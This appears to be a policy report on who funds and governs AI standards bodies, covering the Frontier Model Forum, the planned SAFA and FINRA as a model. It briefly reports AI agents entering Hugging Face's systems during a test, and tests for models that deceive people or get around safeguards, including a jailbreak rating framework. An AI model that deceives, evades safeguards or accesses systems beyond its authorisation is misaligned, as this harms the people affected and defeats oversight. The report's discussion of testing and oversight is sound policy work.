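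Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, as its *Transparency and Governance* explains. Its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* announced a plan to expand the board to 18 directors and let companies other than the founders hold seats.

An earlier list of directors in Partnership on AI's *Our Team* includes nine from companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine include people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, four universities and research institutes, and the BBC. Companies and non-profits have equal numbers of seats only if the BBC, a public broadcaster, counts as a non-profit. Partnership on AI announced that the BBC's representative, Jatin Aythora, took over as chair from Apple's Jerremy Holland in 2026.

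No government had a seat on that board. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists some public bodies among the wider membership, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute and UNICEF. It does not list Anthropic, one of the main frontier developers.

The Partnership's tax return for 2024 lists 17 of its 19 voting directors as independent (Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026)). It names the same 18 people as the earlier list, so at least seven of the nine company directors must be among the 17. This is correct under American tax rules, which define independence mainly by whether the organisation pays a director or does business with them. A Microsoft executive can therefore count as independent of the Partnership. An AI standards body would need a definition that also covers a director's employer and shareholdings.

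The directors approve the Partnership's strategy but do not decide the findings of individual projects, so a company cannot use its board seat to vote down an unwelcome report. Companies also give their main contributions without tying them to particular projects. These rules limit direct interference, but companies still provided 53 per cent of revenue in 2025, and philanthropy provided the rest. The Ford Foundation has both funded the Partnership and employed one of its directors.

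The Partnership on AI is small beside the companies it advises, with 28 employees and revenue of $9.0 million in 2024. It spent $8.4 million that year, after a deficit of about $1.5 million in 2023. In May 2026 it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a joint fund set up by philanthropies (Partnership on AI, 2026). That is about 6 per cent of its 2024 revenue, so even a modest grant can affect what its staff have time to do.

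The Partnership's staff mostly produce guidance and research. Eighteen supporting organisations supplied case studies of how they had applied its framework on synthetic media, such as AI-generated video. NIST, the American government's standards agency, cited another Partnership report, on how developers document the effects of their models after release. Companies can learn from this work, but it does not require them to pass a test or withhold a model.

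### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role". Access Now had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically.

In its letter, Access Now also objected to the Partnership's publications. It argued that members disagreed too much for the publications to be of much use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but taken no position on its use.

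Members had opposing interests on that question. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known suppliers of the technology (VentureBeat, 2020). More than half of the Partnership's 100 or so members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, but this majority did not lead to a common position.

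Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice took time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She said companies had made some incremental changes, and cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

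The resignation does not prove that companies blocked a ban, and the Partnership was able to take a firm position on other subjects, such as when it opposed using algorithms to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. But an organisation that seeks consensus between the sellers of a product and the people who want to ban it will probably struggle to recommend a ban.

Lyons's claim about changes inside companies is also hard to check. She declined to name the companies behind some of her examples, and the Partnership rarely disclosed which members contributed to its policy papers. A standards body could publish each member's comments on a draft and the drafters' replies, so outsiders could see who argued for what.

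### The Frontier Model Forum: developers only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, who all work for member companies, mostly in policy or public affairs. One of them, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, was also on the Partnership's earlier list of directors.

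A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires companies to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's release;
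- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders;
- take part in the Forum's work and help to fund its safety efforts for at least three years.

These conditions exclude governments, foundations, and companies that use frontier models but do not build or deploy them at scale. They also require that a company's safety review be able to stop a release, but not that it has ever done so.

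When the companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, they promised an advisory board with members from varied backgrounds, and consultation with governments and civil society (Frontier Model Forum). The Forum's *Our mission* now describes an executive director and a board of member representatives, but no advisory board. If an AI standards body is to give outside members a role, its founders should write those members' seats into its statutes before it starts work.

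When the Forum launched, some observers worried that the companies would write their own rules. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2023) argued that policymakers, not the Forum, had to guard against undue influence. That is hard for governments that lack the technical staff to challenge what companies tell them.

The Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue, all from members' fees, rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025. The Forum's *Publications* lists five technical reports and 18 issue briefs published by July 2026, on subjects such as biological and cyber thresholds, outside assessments and the security of AI agents. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it comments on government proposals and gave evidence to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

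In March 2025 the Forum's members also signed an agreement to share sensitive information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Companies may be more willing to discuss these matters with each other than in front of a board that includes rival governments. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments and civil society, but the agreement covers only member companies.

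In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a framework for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. A jailbreak is a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others could discover it, and the combined scores place it in a tier. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December and planned to review them in consultation with its members.

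This is close to what a standards body would do. A common scale could help companies fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, and the Forum plans to test whether different assessors give similar ratings. But the framework rates a jailbreak after someone has found it. It does not set a level of risk at which a company must withdraw a model, and companies have the most to lose from that kind of rule.

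According to Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice*, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, wants formal standards that are as rigorous as ISO's but produced much faster. The Forum can already publish faster than ISO because it has six members with similar businesses. Adding governments and civil society groups would probably slow it down, but they could question judgements that all six companies share.

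### Paying for independent tests

The Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support research on frontier AI risks and independent evaluations. The philanthropic donors included Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and technology investor. The fund totals about $12 million. The philanthropic donors have no seats on the Forum's board.

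At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* emphasised that Meridian did so independently. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over managing the fund, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

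That November the Frontier Model Forum, an association run by AI developers, chose 11 recipients from over 100 proposals and awarded them more than $5.2 million for work on the safety of the developers' products. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, among the recipients.

The fund has paid for useful research. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. The companies, regulators and academic researchers can all use it. A developer might even prefer demanding tests if they help it find problems before its customers or a regulator do.

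An evaluator hoping for another grant may avoid a subject that would embarrass the companies. Nobody can tell from the published awards whether this has happened, because they do not include proposals that researchers never submitted. The fund also lost its outside administrator when Meridian closed, without anyone having to decide that independence no longer mattered. A standards body could name a replacement administrator in advance, or suspend new grants until it found one.

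### Current AI: all three kinds of funder, but no safety standards

Governments, foundations and companies fund Current AI, which they launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* lists France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria among the governments. Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur and McGovern foundations also contributed, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025).

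Current AI started with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years (MacArthur Foundation). The initial sum is more than 40 times the Partnership's 2024 revenue, although that money has to last several years.

Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, described the foundation's purpose as creating "public goods" in AI. The foundation funds wider access to data, open-source tools, and ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects, but it does not write safety standards. A developer can support a public dataset without accepting any limit on its own models, which may help explain why such different funders could agree.

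Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, also appeared on the Partnership's earlier list of directors, representing AI Collaborative, which funds Current AI. Such overlaps are common in a small field and can help organisations work together, but they also mean that separate bodies may get advice from the same people. A new standards body should therefore ask its directors to declare their other board seats as well as their jobs.

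### The EU code: consultation without a company vote

More than a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission whom Acosta quotes. The Commission's AI Office organised the meetings, and independent chairs, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decided what to change after each round of comments.

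Participants had unequal access to the drafters. The AI Office held separate workshops where companies that provide AI models could talk to the chairs, while civil society groups had to rely more on written comments and large online meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the workshops gave the companies privileged access.

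In its description of the process, the Commission defended the workshops on the grounds that the model providers would have to apply the code. This is a reasonable argument for consulting companies in detail, since a rule that no developer can apply has little use. The Commission also promised to give the other participants minutes, but these arrive after the meeting, when participants can no longer challenge a company's claim in front of the chairs. A standards body could invite a few outside experts to every technical meeting with developers.

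The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, approved the finished code, according to Partnership on AI. By early August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the EU's AI Act.

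The code went ahead despite Meta's refusal, and the company still had to show in some other way that it complied with the Act. If the code had needed the consent of all the largest developers, Meta could have blocked it or demanded changes. The EU did not need that consent because it already had a law to enforce, whereas the Partnership and the Forum depend on companies choosing to take part.

### Who sits on the technical committees

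Companies are also well represented on the committees that write more detailed AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have a joint committee that drafts standards to support the AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that about 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and that about 9 per cent came from civil society groups.

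Those numbers do not measure influence on the text. Some company experts may disagree with each other, and a few well-prepared civil society experts can change a draft. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has its own view of what the balance should be. Still, employers pay for much of the time spent on committee work, and a company can spare an engineer for several years more easily than a small charity can.

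National standards bodies, one for each country, cast the formal votes at ISO and its partner IEC. This prevents a company from buying extra votes, but a multinational can place employees in the delegations of several countries. The vote count would not show how many of the national positions the same employer had helped to form. An AI body could limit the number of drafters from any one corporate group, wherever they live, and pay the expenses of experts whose employers cannot.

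### Foundations and donors with shares in AI companies

Designs that use foundations to counterbalance companies assume that the two have different interests, which is not always true in AI. Some of the largest charitable fortunes in the field depend on the value of a developer. The clearest example is the OpenAI Foundation, which says it controls the company OpenAI Group and owns a significant part of it.

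When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said the OpenAI Foundation held a stake of about 26 per cent, worth around $130 billion. At that valuation, a safety rule that made the company worth 1 per cent less would cost the foundation about $1.3 billion, more than three times what Current AI started with. The foundation might support the rule anyway, because its charitable purpose is to ensure that AI benefits humanity. But it would have as large a financial interest in the result as many companies.

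The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and all but one of the foundation's own directors also vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the foundation's board, although he owns no shares in OpenAI. Critics have asked how independent the foundation can be when the head of the company helps to govern it. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, has replied that the structure keeps "mission-focused governance" at the centre.

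Taylor's argument is about control of OpenAI. A charity may well be better placed than ordinary shareholders to make the company put safety before profit. But on a standards board, the foundation would also vote on rules for OpenAI's competitors, and its mission would not remove that conflict of interest. Recusal would not help much, because the foundation, like a developer, would have a stake in almost every standard.

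Individual donors can have similar interests. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as a participant. Schmidt and his wife founded Schmidt Sciences. Of the AI Safety Fund's eight named supporters, four were AI developers, one was an investor in Anthropic and one was a charity co-founded by another Anthropic investor.

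Tallinn has said that he welcomed a developer that cared about safety but worried about adding another competitor to the field. His investment in Anthropic does not mean that he wants weak rules, and he has given large sums to people who warn about AI. But he could profit from a standard that treated Anthropic more leniently than its rivals, whatever his reasons for supporting it.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. He is the main donor to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. He has reportedly moved much of his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle. This reduces his personal gain, but the non-profit will have more money to give away if Anthropic's value rises. Researchers who hope for grants may be aware of this.

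Some charities also belong to companies or trade associations. The Partnership's members include Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and a foundation linked to BSA, a software industry association. If a standards body let non-profits choose their own representatives, these charities could vote for the representatives meant to counterbalance the companies.

A new body could sort its members by their financial interests instead of their legal form. A foundation that gets most of its wealth from one AI developer would join the company constituency, while one with a small, indirect holding could stay with the other foundations and declare the holding. Gavi's exemption for investments under an independent manager would suit a foundation with a varied portfolio, but not one whose trustees know that most of its money is in a single AI company.

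## The FINRA model and the AI companies' planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but they are planning a second organisation with firmer standards. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes its industry's rules and can expel firms that break them, but a government agency supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted government supervision too but, according to press reports based on unnamed sources, now intend to start without it.

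### How FINRA governs brokers

FINRA is a non-profit corporation formed in 2007, when the brokers' self-regulatory association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that loses its membership loses most of its business. More than 3,000 firms are members.

FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on the board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, mid-sized firms one and large firms three. An AI body could use a similar rule to stop the biggest developers from filling every company seat.

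The public majority can be small. On a board with 11 public governors and 10 from the industry, the firms have a majority if one public governor regularly sides with them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a related worry, "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and the board's priorities may change with them.

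FINRA's members fund it through fees based on their revenue, registered staff and trading. Unlike a donor to Gavi, a broker cannot withdraw its money in protest without giving up its membership. FINRA also collects fines, but its financial principles prohibit it from considering them when setting staff pay.

FINRA must file each proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment and normally has 45 days to approve or reject it. The SEC can extend this to up to 240 days. Some changes, including many to fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

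FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand their records. If they bring a case, a hearing panel can fine or suspend a firm, expel it, or bar a person from the industry. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Brokers have recently challenged these powers in court. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered that Alpine Securities, a firm in Utah, be expelled. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of violating the panel's order and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA, a private organisation, was using government power without proper government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but otherwise let FINRA's case continue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

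Another challenge concerns fines. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that someone the SEC seeks to fine for fraud has a right to a jury trial. Some brokers argue that they should have the same right in FINRA's cases.

An American AI body could face similar lawsuits if Congress barred developers from selling models without the body's approval. Refusing approval would have much the same effect as expelling a broker, so a court might insist that a government agency review the decision before it took effect. The law would need to provide for a quick review, because a developer can lose its lead over competitors if it is delayed by a few months.

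### Hassabis's proposal

The AI companies' plan originated with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He left many of the details to others.

| Subject | What Hassabis proposes | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A public–private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight | Which agency would supervise it and whether that agency would approve its rules |
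| Board | Members would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives | The number of seats, who would fill them and whether independents would have a majority |
| Money | Mostly from industry, with enough for leading specialists and large-scale computing | How to divide the cost and whether a company could stop paying |
| Scope | Models that reach certain benchmark scores, whether open or closed and wherever they come from | The benchmarks and scores |
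| First stage | Developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release | What would happen if a model did badly |
| Second stage | Once the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market | Who would decide that the tests were ready and who would hear appeals |
| After release | Developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities | Deadlines and powers to withdraw a model |
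| Other countries | The American scheme would be a starting point for shared international standards | Whether other governments would have seats or votes |

The body would write the test procedures and help carry them out. It would work on national security tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government's large research centres. Other tests would check whether models try to deceive people or get around safeguards. At first the body would develop tests in consultation with the companies and update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

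A 30-day review would leave little spare time, because 30 days usually contain 20 to 22 weekdays and the EU's safety chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. Hassabis says "up to" 30 days, so some reviews could be shorter. If testers found a serious problem in the third week, they would probably have to delay the release or skip the retest.

Review before release would also miss dangers that arise while a company is developing or testing a model. For example, the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July did so during a test at OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that the companies also give evaluators access to internal systems, under multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access. A company then couldn't quietly withdraw funding while still providing access, or the reverse.

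The benchmark threshold could also let dangerous models go unreviewed. Models below it would be exempt, and Hassabis wants the body to update it as AI improves. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that needed review this year might be exempt next year, even though it could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability alongside the moving one for general capability.

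Under Hassabis's proposal, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. FINRA has no equivalent power. Such a decision would affect competition between companies more than almost any test would, but Hassabis does not explain who would make it.

### A different division of the work

Nguyen and colleagues would split these jobs between different organisations. They compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, a system that badly damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would therefore fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested" only with money from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. They suggest, for example, pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience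 of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

Their plan would need someone to replace the industry's money for writing standards, which would give foundations and governments an obvious role. But a foundation with a large stake in an AI developer would not count as neutral.

They also want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would have little reason to accept standards from a body that American companies fund and the American government supervises. A few foreign seats would let allies question a draft before American companies had built their testing systems around it, though they would not remove the problem.

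Unlike the findings of FINRA's inspections, test results could contain military secrets. An organisation with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would also be a valuable target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing a general rating, giving the detailed findings only to the developer, and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. They want the founders to agree on these categories before the first test, because secrecy tends to expand when nobody defines its limits. The arrangement would still make it hard for foreign board members to check the most important findings.

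### What Amodei and Altman want

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for a slower pace of AI development. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* put outside evaluators first in a three-part plan that also included industry coordination on pace and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). These evaluators could notice problems long before a 30-day review began. But no outside authority guarantees their access, so Anthropic could later restrict it.

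OpenAI has put more emphasis on government action. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the world needed national and international standards for frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for formal American safety standards and a regulatory body.

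Lehane said something similar in June, when President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. He said safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with technical expertise and input from a wide range of groups (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and Google also welcomed the order. A private standards body could be a temporary step towards what OpenAI says it wants, but it could also make legislators feel less urgency.

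### From federal oversight to a private authority

Three days after Hassabis published his idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration, according to unnamed sources cited by The Information.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of that report. It attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

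The companies have publicly confirmed only part of the plan. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. Unnamed people told The Information, for its 24 September report, that the body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight, and that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have launched.

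According to 李's account, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to run tests too. If SAFA only certified auditors, it would need fewer staff and less access to secret models, but it would depend on others to find dangers. If it ran its own tests, its funders would be paying the people who judged their products.

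The people under discussion for the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The list also included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and had contacted Prabhakar. Others had not yet heard from the organisers, and some may no longer be under consideration.

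Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it would be to find experts without conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and might seek a certificate from SAFA. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Both know the subject well, and SAFA could still use their expertise if Barnes stayed out of decisions on certifying METR and Christiano did not judge models from OpenAI or its rivals.

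The reports do not make clear who could join, how members would vote or what would happen to a company that ignored a standard. They also do not mention any seats for governments or foundations. Having a famous former official as chair might make SAFA look more independent, but the companies' control would depend on who could appoint and dismiss the chair.

### The charge that it is a cartel

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that nobody disputed the need for guardrails and that the argument was about who wrote them and whose interests they protected. Gomez wrote this before the details of SAFA became public. Cohere, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has signed the Paris Call, which suggests that he does not oppose all shared rules.

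Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, so Cohere might have nothing to submit. The exemption would not give smaller companies a say over rules that may later cover them. Banks or government departments might also demand a SAFA certificate from every supplier, including exempt ones. A small developer would then have to pay for testing to keep those customers.

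American competition law addresses this kind of dispute through the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually allow companies to write technical standards together because common standards can help customers, but they look at how the companies behaved and what effect the standard had.

The best-known warning is a 1980 vote on an electrical safety code. The private association that wrote the code was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against their competitor's product, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found against Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, and awarded a plastic conduit manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law tripled. In 1988 the US Supreme Court rejected Allied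 Tube's claim that its effort to influence the code was immune from competition law, even though many governments adopted the code as law.

Steel makers in that case had raised safety concerns about plastic, as AI companies might about an open model. A company can sincerely believe that a competitor's product is dangerous and still gain from excluding it. SAFA would be in a safer position if it based its standards on published evidence and had a panel without company members hear appeals.

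A 2004 American law gives standards organisations some legal protection. Courts must weigh a standard's benefits against its harms, and an organisation that has notified the authorities pays only actual damages if it loses, rather than triple damages. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals system and decisions by consensus. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. SAFA would therefore have legal as well as political reasons to give seats to people from outside the largest developers.

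Government supervision can protect an industry body from competition law more fully. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply competition law to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them. SAFA would have no regulator like the SEC supervising it. A joint decision to slow development would be especially risky, because competitors who agree to delay products may be restricting what customers can buy. If Congress or an agency ordered the slowdown, the companies would have a much better defence.

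### Open models and Chinese developers

Open-weight models are harder for a standards body to handle because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and change them. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can add a safeguard after release or switch the model off, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one. Strict tests before release are therefore easier to justify for open models, but they could also protect closed-model companies from cheaper competition.

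According to 李, Meta and many open-model developers would probably stay outside the first round of SAFA's assessments. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Staying outside would save them some early costs, but closed-model companies could then set the thresholds without them. Hassabis's plan includes open-source representatives on the board. SAFA could keep that part by giving open-model developers seats before it writes its first threshold.

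The founders also have a commercial reason to care about open models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told the site that many of the companies' safety concerns were genuine and that cheaper rivals threatened their business. A particular rule could therefore be unfair even if the companies were sincere.

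Many of the cheaper models come from China. Under Hassabis's second stage, a Chinese frontier model would have to pass the American tests before deployment in the United States. The law could apply to American cloud companies that offered the model, but it would have little effect on people who downloaded it to their own machines. SAFA would lack even that power. It could test a Chinese open model and publish the results, since the weights are available, but it could not make the developer share a model before release or report an incident.

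A standard that covered only American companies would still be useful while they made the most dangerous models. But if open models can match those models in about four months, the benefit might not last long. American developers would also resist expensive tests that their Chinese competitors could avoid. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept an authority that three American companies created, so extending the standards to China would probably require a separate agreement between governments.

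### CAISSI, the government's testing centre

The United States already has a public organisation that evaluates frontier models, but it is weak. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISSI's budget is only slightly larger than the Partnership on AI's 2024 revenue.

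CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

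In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

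These problems strengthen the case for SAFA as a source of technical expertise, but they also make SAFA harder to supervise. The SEC has its own specialists, who can question FINRA's rules and disciplinary decisions. An agency with CAISSI's budget would struggle to check a body that could draw on several of the world's richest companies. Putting CAISSI formally above SAFA would achieve little unless Congress also gave CAISSI more staff, access to the same models SAFA sees, and protection from political interference.

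### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies announced a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

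Each company promises four layers of control. It must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then examines the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor and agree to different tests, so clean reports from two companies may not mean the same thing. SAFA could improve on this by certifying auditors and requiring comparable tests, although companies would still pay for the audits.

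In a White House statement reported by CNA, the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make delays easier to notice, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. A company could also meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor with very limited access.

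The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which could eventually become law. Unlike SAFA's reported founding group, they include Meta and Nvidia. Zuckerberg had rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety, but he described the Accord as a starting point for such standards. He may support it because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls. If the meetings began to set common limits on models, his support would be a better test of whether the industry could agree.

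Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work. Clayton supervised FINRA when he was chairman of the SEC. The force's other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The FTC enforces competition law and might have to investigate the industry's standards.

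California may impose public oversight sooner than Washington. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published expert recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set basic safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the development of AI that designs its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These powers are still proposals, but California has already passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. An auditor with a SAFA certificate might therefore still have to meet the state's requirements.

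## Published designs for an international AI standards body

Weeks before Hassabis published his plan, AI executives asked the G7 governments to share some oversight duties with AI companies through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to divide the seats, votes and costs of an international standards body.

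### Sharing AI and setting limits on it

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described four possible institutions. Five of the 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor.

| Institution | Main job | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel |
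| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi and the Global Fund |
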